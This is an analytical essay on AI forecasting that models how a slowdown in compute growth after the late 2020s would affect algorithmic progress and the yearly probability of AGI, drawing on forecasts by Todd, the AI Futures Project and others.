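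In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

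Algorithmic progress has therefore probably sped up at some leading companies, though by less than the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss. This evidence doesn't show whether that progress could continue if compute grew slowly, because the companies were adding chips quickly throughout 2026.

### What if AI does the research?

Whitfill and colleagues state that the time-horizon model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. If AI labour can replace experiments, the predicted delays are too long.

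AI has already made some researchers more productive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that this implies coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher can achieve. But doubling labour once gives only a temporary boost. With the appendix's weights, it would eventually raise efficiency about 1.55-fold, which is roughly the progress AI would make in six months if compute growth had slowed to 1.55-fold a year.

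Research labour would have to grow about elevenfold every year to offset such a slowdown completely. No company could hire people that quickly. Todd estimates that effective compute now grows twelvefold a year. AI labour might grow fast enough while that continues, but probably not after compute growth slows.

Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that its labour grows in line with effective compute because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. With the appendix's weights, doubling efficiency would double research labour, which would raise efficiency by another factor of 1.56 (2^0.64). Each round of gains would be smaller than the last, so progress wouldn't accelerate indefinitely. But even if compute grew only 1.55-fold a year, efficiency would grow about 3.1-fold a year, close to today's rate.

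If the exponent were above 1 instead of 0.64, each round would be larger than the last, and progress could accelerate without more chips. The 0.64 comes from estimates about human researchers at one company, so it is a rough guide to what AI researchers could do. Smarter AI might choose better experiments, which would raise the exponent. The exponent would be lower if important ideas can only be tested in very large training runs, because a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

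### How long before a slowdown shows

AI progress would slow some time after compute growth did. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute scaling slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn how to use much larger training systems and to find data for them. They also keep discovering useful methods with the chips they have, though this gradually gets harder.

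The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half, partly because companies could use their existing chips and employees better if they weren't constantly expanding. Whitfill and colleagues expect efficiency growth to adjust faster, moving halfway to its new rate within months while compute grows quickly, and somewhat more slowly after a slowdown.

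Much of this disagreement depends on λ, which describes how much research speeds up when more experiments are run. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of research, and the rate of algorithmic progress would halve about nine months after compute stopped growing. If λ is roughly 0.24 to 0.36, the halving would take two to three years. Research depends less on the number of experiments running at once when λ is lower, so it takes longer to slow after that number stops rising.

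The table uses the model's equation for efficiency and assumes that compute growth drops abruptly from fourfold to 1.55-fold a year.

| Years after the drop | Efficiency growth a year if λ = 1 | Efficiency growth a year if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 1 | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 10 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |

Both columns eventually reach the same rate of about 1.5-fold. With the lower λ, AI still benefits a decade later from the earlier compute boom. A gradual slowdown in compute would spread the change over even more time.

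### Three cases for the 2030s

The next table shows how fast effective compute would grow if yearly growth in physical compute fell from fourfold to 1.55-fold, a drop of about 68% on a logarithmic scale. In the three cases, growth in algorithmic efficiency starts at Todd's threefold rate and falls by the same 68%, by half as much (34%), or not at all.

| Case | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Pace compared with today | Years per order of magnitude |
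|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3-fold | 12-fold | 100% | 0.9 |
| Algorithms slow fully with compute | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 32% | 2.9 |
| Algorithms slow half as much | 2.1-fold | 3.2-fold | 47% | 2.0 |
| Algorithms don't slow | 3-fold | 4.7-fold | 62% | 1.5 |

With Epoch AI's sixfold efficiency gains as the starting point, the pace in the last two cases would rise to 51% and 70% of today's. If compute grew only 1.38-fold a year, as it would if price-performance improved more modestly, the pace in the three cases would be 23%, 40% and 57% of today's. AI progress therefore slows considerably even if algorithms keep improving at their present rate, because physical compute now provides more than half of the growth.

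The full slowdown fits a future where companies cut back on research staff as well as chips, perhaps after a crash. If they kept hiring at OpenAI's rate, efficiency growth would fall by about 40% in the version of the model that includes researchers, which is close to the middle case. Algorithmic progress would hardly slow if AI did nearly all the research and its labour grew with effective compute.

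Algorithms might keep improving even if companies limited their largest training runs, as long as they limited nothing else. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies under such a limit would accumulate unused algorithmic advances and could catch up quickly if the limit were lifted. A chip shortage, by contrast, would also restrict experiments.

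The middle case is the best guess for the mid-2030s if AGI has not arrived by then. AI will probably do much of the research, but if it could do all of it, AGI would be hard to rule out. For the first two or three years after compute growth slows, progress should be closer to the case in which algorithms keep improving at the same rate, because researchers will still be working through ideas that earlier growth made possible.

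## Does slower, steady growth remove the predicted drop in the yearly chance of AGI?

If AGI has not arrived by the mid-2030s, AI will probably be improving at about half of today's pace. The yearly chance of AGI may not halve, because it also depends on how close AI has come to AGI by then.

### The formula

The scaling-window argument assumes that AI becomes AGI at some unknown level of effective compute. The yearly chance is then roughly

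yearly chance ≈ *g* × *p*,

where *g* is the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows that year. *p* is the probability that one more order of magnitude is enough for AGI, given that the levels already passed were not. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, *g* is 1, and if *p* is 10%, the yearly chance is 10%. If growth slows to about threefold, *g* is 0.5 and the yearly chance falls to 5%.

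The taper objection concerns *g*, but *p* changes too, because each year without AGI rules out some levels of effective compute as enough for AGI. Whether this raises or lowers *p* depends on one's initial beliefs about how much effective compute AGI requires.

### An example with twelve orders of magnitude

Suppose physical compute grows 3.55-fold a year for five more years and then 1.55-fold a year, the rate several forecasters expect after the slowdown. Its contribution to *g* then drops from 0.55 to 0.19. At Todd's threefold rate, algorithms add another 0.48, so *g* is 1.03 today. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* uses similar figures, about 0.5 each from compute and algorithms.

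After the slowdown, *g* falls to 0.36 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, 0.51 if it slows half as much, and 0.67 if it doesn't slow at all.

Assume that AGI needs at most 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that every level up to that limit is equally likely to be the one required. In the first year, the chance of AGI is 1.03 / 12, or about 9%. After five years without AGI, effective compute has grown by 5.14 orders of magnitude, leaving 6.86. If growth continued at the same pace, the chance in the sixth year would be 1.03 / 6.86, or 15%.

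Multiplying the chances of getting through each of the first five years without AGI confirms the arithmetic:

0.914 × 0.906 × 0.897 × 0.885 × 0.870 = 0.572,

which equals 6.86 / 12. The chance of AGI within five years is therefore 43%.

In the last row of the table, *g* falls in a straight line from 1.03 to 0.36 over five years instead of dropping at once.

| Growth after the fifth year | Chance in year 6 | Chance in year 8 | Chance in year 10 | Total chance over ten years |
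|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15% | 21% | 37% | 86% |
| Sudden slowdown, algorithms keep their pace | 10% | 12% | 16% | 71% |
| Sudden slowdown, algorithms slow half as much | 7% | 9% | 11% | 64% |
| Sudden slowdown, algorithms slow in proportion | 5% | 6% | 7% | 58% |
| Taper, algorithms slow in proportion | 14% | 14% | 11% | 72% |

In this example, a taper replaces the sudden drop in the yearly chance of AGI with a gradual decline. With a sudden proportional slowdown, the yearly chance falls from 13% in the fifth year to 5% in the sixth. With a taper to the same final growth rate, it stays near 14% for three years and then eases to about 10% in year 11. AGI is 14 percentage points more likely within the decade with the taper than with the sudden slowdown.

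The speed of algorithmic progress matters just as much. If compute growth slows suddenly but algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the total chance of AGI over ten years is almost the same as with the taper. In year 11, however, the yearly chance is 19%, compared with 10% at the end of the taper.

### If the requirement has no upper limit

These results depend heavily on the 12-order limit. By the end of the taper, only 3.4 possible orders of magnitude remain, so *p* has risen from 8% to 29%, which offsets the slower growth.

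Suppose instead that there is no known upper limit, and that each further order of magnitude has a 1-in-12 chance of being enough, however many have already failed. *p* then stays at 8%, and the yearly chance rises and falls with growth. It starts at about 9%, as before, but falls to 3% if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, 4% if it slows half as much, and 6% if it doesn't slow. A taper spreads the fall over five years but ends at the same level. The total chance over ten years is 59% with no slowdown, 45% with a sudden proportional slowdown, and 53% with the taper.

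Forecasters have tried to estimate the compute requirement, but their methods don't provide a firm limit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes one method that starts from the human brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson later used the same kind of estimate in a model that also included AI speeding up research. His model originally gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates AI's performance on benchmarks.

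The brain is evidence that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence, but not that today's training methods would produce it with a similar amount. A sensible forecast therefore leaves some probability for requirements far beyond 12 orders of magnitude, so the yearly chance rises less than in the first example.

### How confident in early AGI the objection has to be

If every level up to some limit is equally likely, there is a simple test for whether a sudden slowdown pushes the yearly chance below today's level. The chance stays at or above today's level only if

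probability of AGI before the slowdown ≥ fraction by which progress slows.

In the example, progress slows by 65% if algorithms slow in proportion, by 50% if they slow half as much, and by 35% if they don't slow. The probability of AGI in the first five years is 43%. The yearly chance therefore stays above today's level only if algorithms keep their pace.

The yearly chance stays at or above its starting level only if AGI needs at most about eight more orders of magnitude in the proportional case, ten in the middle case and 15 if algorithms don't slow. The starting level is about 13% if AGI needs at most eight orders of magnitude and 7% if it needs at most 15.

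This is another problem for the taper objection. Someone who thinks AGI needs at most eight more orders of magnitude can accept a severe slowdown and still deny that the yearly chance will fall below today's level. But they must also give AGI about a 65% chance of arriving within the five fast years, which concedes most of the scaling-window argument. Someone who thinks early AGI is unlikely should usually expect the yearly chance to fall below today's level once progress slows sharply.

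A gradual taper weakens the test because effective compute grows more before its growth slows to the final rate. In the 12-order example, it grows by another 3.5 orders of magnitude during the taper, enough to keep the yearly chance of AGI slightly above 9% even though algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

### Falling below what?

People can disagree about whether the yearly chance of AGI drops because they compare it with different things. Slower growth makes the chance lower than faster growth would at the same point, since *p* is the same and *g* is smaller. This drop occurs however gradually growth tapers. Whether the chance also falls below today's level depends on the requirement.

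If algorithms keep improving at the same pace in the 12-order example, the chance of AGI in the sixth year is 10%. That is down from 13% the year before and well below the 15% expected without a slowdown, but slightly above today's 9%.

The length of the remaining wait is a better test of the claim that AGI arrives either by about 2030 or much later. If AGI has not arrived by the time the yearly chance settles at 10%, the median wait from then is about seven years. At 5%, it is 13 to 14 years, and at 3%, it is 23. "Much later" would therefore be misleading at 10% but fair at 3%.

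### What if AGI depends on something other than compute?

AGI may require a new idea, or time for AI to gather experience in the real world. In that case, part of the yearly chance doesn't depend on the growth of effective compute. Suppose this part is 3 of today's 9 percentage points. With an open-ended requirement and a proportional slowdown, the other 6 points shrink to about 2, so the yearly chance falls to 5% instead of 3%.

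However, ideas depend partly on compute. Todd writes in an article for 80,000 Hours that researchers have found a new driver of AI progress every year or two, such as training models to reason, and a more fundamental advance about once a decade. Todd expects this to continue as long as the computing power and talent devoted to AI keep rising. If both slow dramatically, Todd thinks progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. That is 29–40% of the old pace, close to the proportional case in the examples.

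Gathering real-world experience depends less on having more chips. Some tasks may require years of data collection because their results take years to appear, and robots may have to spread through the economy before AI can learn from them. Such delays lower the yearly chance of AGI in the late 2020s and shift some of that probability into the 2030s. The yearly chance could then hold steady or even rise as compute growth slows, but only because it was lower when compute was growing quickly.

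### The yearly chances that forecasts imply

Few forecasters publish yearly chances, but one can calculate them from the probabilities they give for different dates. If *a* is the probability that a milestone is still unreached at the start of a period, *b* the probability at its end and *n* the number of years, the average yearly chance is

1 − (*b* / *a*)^(1/*n*).

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. This milestone is an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, which is short of AGI. The probability of not having reached it falls from 90% to 50% between mid-2027 and mid-2032, which implies a yearly chance of 11%. It then takes more than 52 years to fall to 10%, which implies a yearly chance of 3%.

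These figures are out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had made a similar change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives new percentiles, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The table also shows the chances implied by Todd's rough split, if the 40% for the fast scenario covers October 2026 to the end of 2029.

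| Forecast | Milestone | Earlier yearly chance | Later yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coding | 11% (mid-2027 to mid-2032) | 3% (to 2085) |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coding | 20% (June 2027 to January 2030) | 4% (to October 2070) |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coding | 25% (January 2027 to January 2029) | 7% (to January 2050) |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coding | about 50% (January to November 2027) | about 50% (to April 2030) |
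| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 15% (to the end of 2029) | 11% (2030 to 2035) |

Lifland's forecast moved much earlier between December and August, but the predicted drop in the yearly chance of AGI became steeper. Kokotajlo's forecast has no visible drop because it gives automated coding a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, before slower compute growth would have much effect.

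Averages over the long later periods don't show how the yearly chance changes within them. Halstead's two further probabilities, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, make the path clearer. They imply that the yearly chance tapers from 20% in 2029 to 13% in 2030–2034, before a large fall to under 5% in 2035–2049.

Todd's numbers put the fall in annual probability at about a quarter, from 15% to 11%, which is milder than the article's phrase "decreases substantially" suggests. The fall is also sensitive to small changes in his assumptions. Moving ten percentage points from the fast scenario to the medium one would turn it into a rise, from 10% to 13%, and Todd's estimates can move by more than that from day to day. If the fast scenario ends a year earlier, at the end of 2028, the fall is from 20% to 9%.

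In Todd's forecast, the yearly chance probably drops more after 2035, because the remaining 30% includes futures in which the world looks fairly normal for decades. If half of the futures in that 30% reached the milestone in the next 20 years, the yearly chance would average about 3%.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts and Todd himself also predicted too little progress, though the experts did better than the superforecasters, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to raise the near-term figures in the table, but it helps little in judging the later ones, because compute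 was still growing fast during those 18 months.

### The November 2026 update

In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without this AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as AGI, and their forecasts imply a 31–60% chance per year of reaching it, counting from the date of the update.

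Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. If they simply extrapolate the recent pace without further acceleration, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on whether they include uncertainty in the inputs. Their other simple methods give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate, the median date is February 2027.

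Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median arrival of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 without a deliberate slowdown, which implies a yearly chance of a little over 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even, and says it would be surprising, but not shocking, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

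These forecasts make a later fall in the yearly chance more likely, if AGI doesn't arrive first. If there is no AGI by the end of 2027 and the yearly chance stays at even 31% from 2028 to 2032, the chance that AGI arrives in those five years is 84%. At 60% a year, it is about 99%. Anyone who thinks AGI has a good chance of arriving in 2027 but also a real chance of taking decades must therefore expect the yearly chance to drop at some point.

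Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives two reasons to doubt the update. First, METR's evidence is about AI automating AI research, and progress from there to outperforming experts in every field may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly. This evidence therefore gives little reason to change one's mind about that later step, which sceptics dispute most. Second, Tadepalli thinks more compute for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration.

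If the second point is right, the acceleration could fade when chip supplies stop growing so quickly. The high yearly chance in the update would then result from the current compute boom, as expected under the scaling-window argument. If AI labour has caused most of the acceleration, a compute slowdown might reduce progress much less. Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why their earlier model was so far off, so their forecast doesn't show which explanation is right.

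### Learning from years without AGI

The yearly chance of AGI can fall even if growth never slows, because every year without AGI is some evidence that it is hard to build. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. The chance in the first year is then 11%. AGI would probably arrive early if it were easy, so as years pass without it, the hard case becomes more likely and the yearly chance falls toward 2%.

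| Years without AGI | Probability that AGI is easy | Yearly chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |

If progress also slows by 65% after five years, the yearly chance drops to 2.5% instead of 7%. On a logarithmic scale, learning accounts for about a third of the total fall and slower growth for the rest. Different starting beliefs could easily reverse these shares.

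Slower growth also makes each year without AGI weaker evidence that AGI is hard. If progress keeps its pace, the probability that AGI is easy falls to 12% after ten years without AGI. If progress slows after five years, that probability is still 20% after ten, because AI has advanced less and so has had fewer chances to reach AGI.

Published forecasts mix both effects. One of the forecasters wrote, in reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, that another year of data should usually reduce uncertainty about the date of automated coding. But if the date seemed to be moving further away, the forecasters might become less certain, because the probability would be spread over more years. The forecaster attributed this partly to the shape of the forecast and partly to slower growth in compute and human labour in later years.

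Lifland's December forecast gives a rough estimate of how much doubts other than slower growth add to the drop. The model alone gave a median of late 2030 and a 90% chance of AGI by 2062, which implies a yearly chance of about 5% after the median. Lifland's own judgement, which also allowed for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, moved the 90% date to 2085 and lowered that yearly chance to 3%. Because the model already included slower growth in compute and labour, the drop from 5% to 3% mainly reflects other doubts.

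AI's abilities when compute growth slows will be better evidence of the chance of AGI than the number of years that have passed. If AI in 2032 can complete month-long projects in most professions, forecasters should expect AGI to require much less compute than if AI still fails at ordinary office work. Todd likewise expects automated coding to remain likely in the early 2030s if AI is close to it by 2029, even though progress will have started to slow. If AI has instead improved a great deal at mathematics and programming but hardly at long, poorly defined tasks, the yearly chance of AGI should fall even if compute keeps growing threefold a year.
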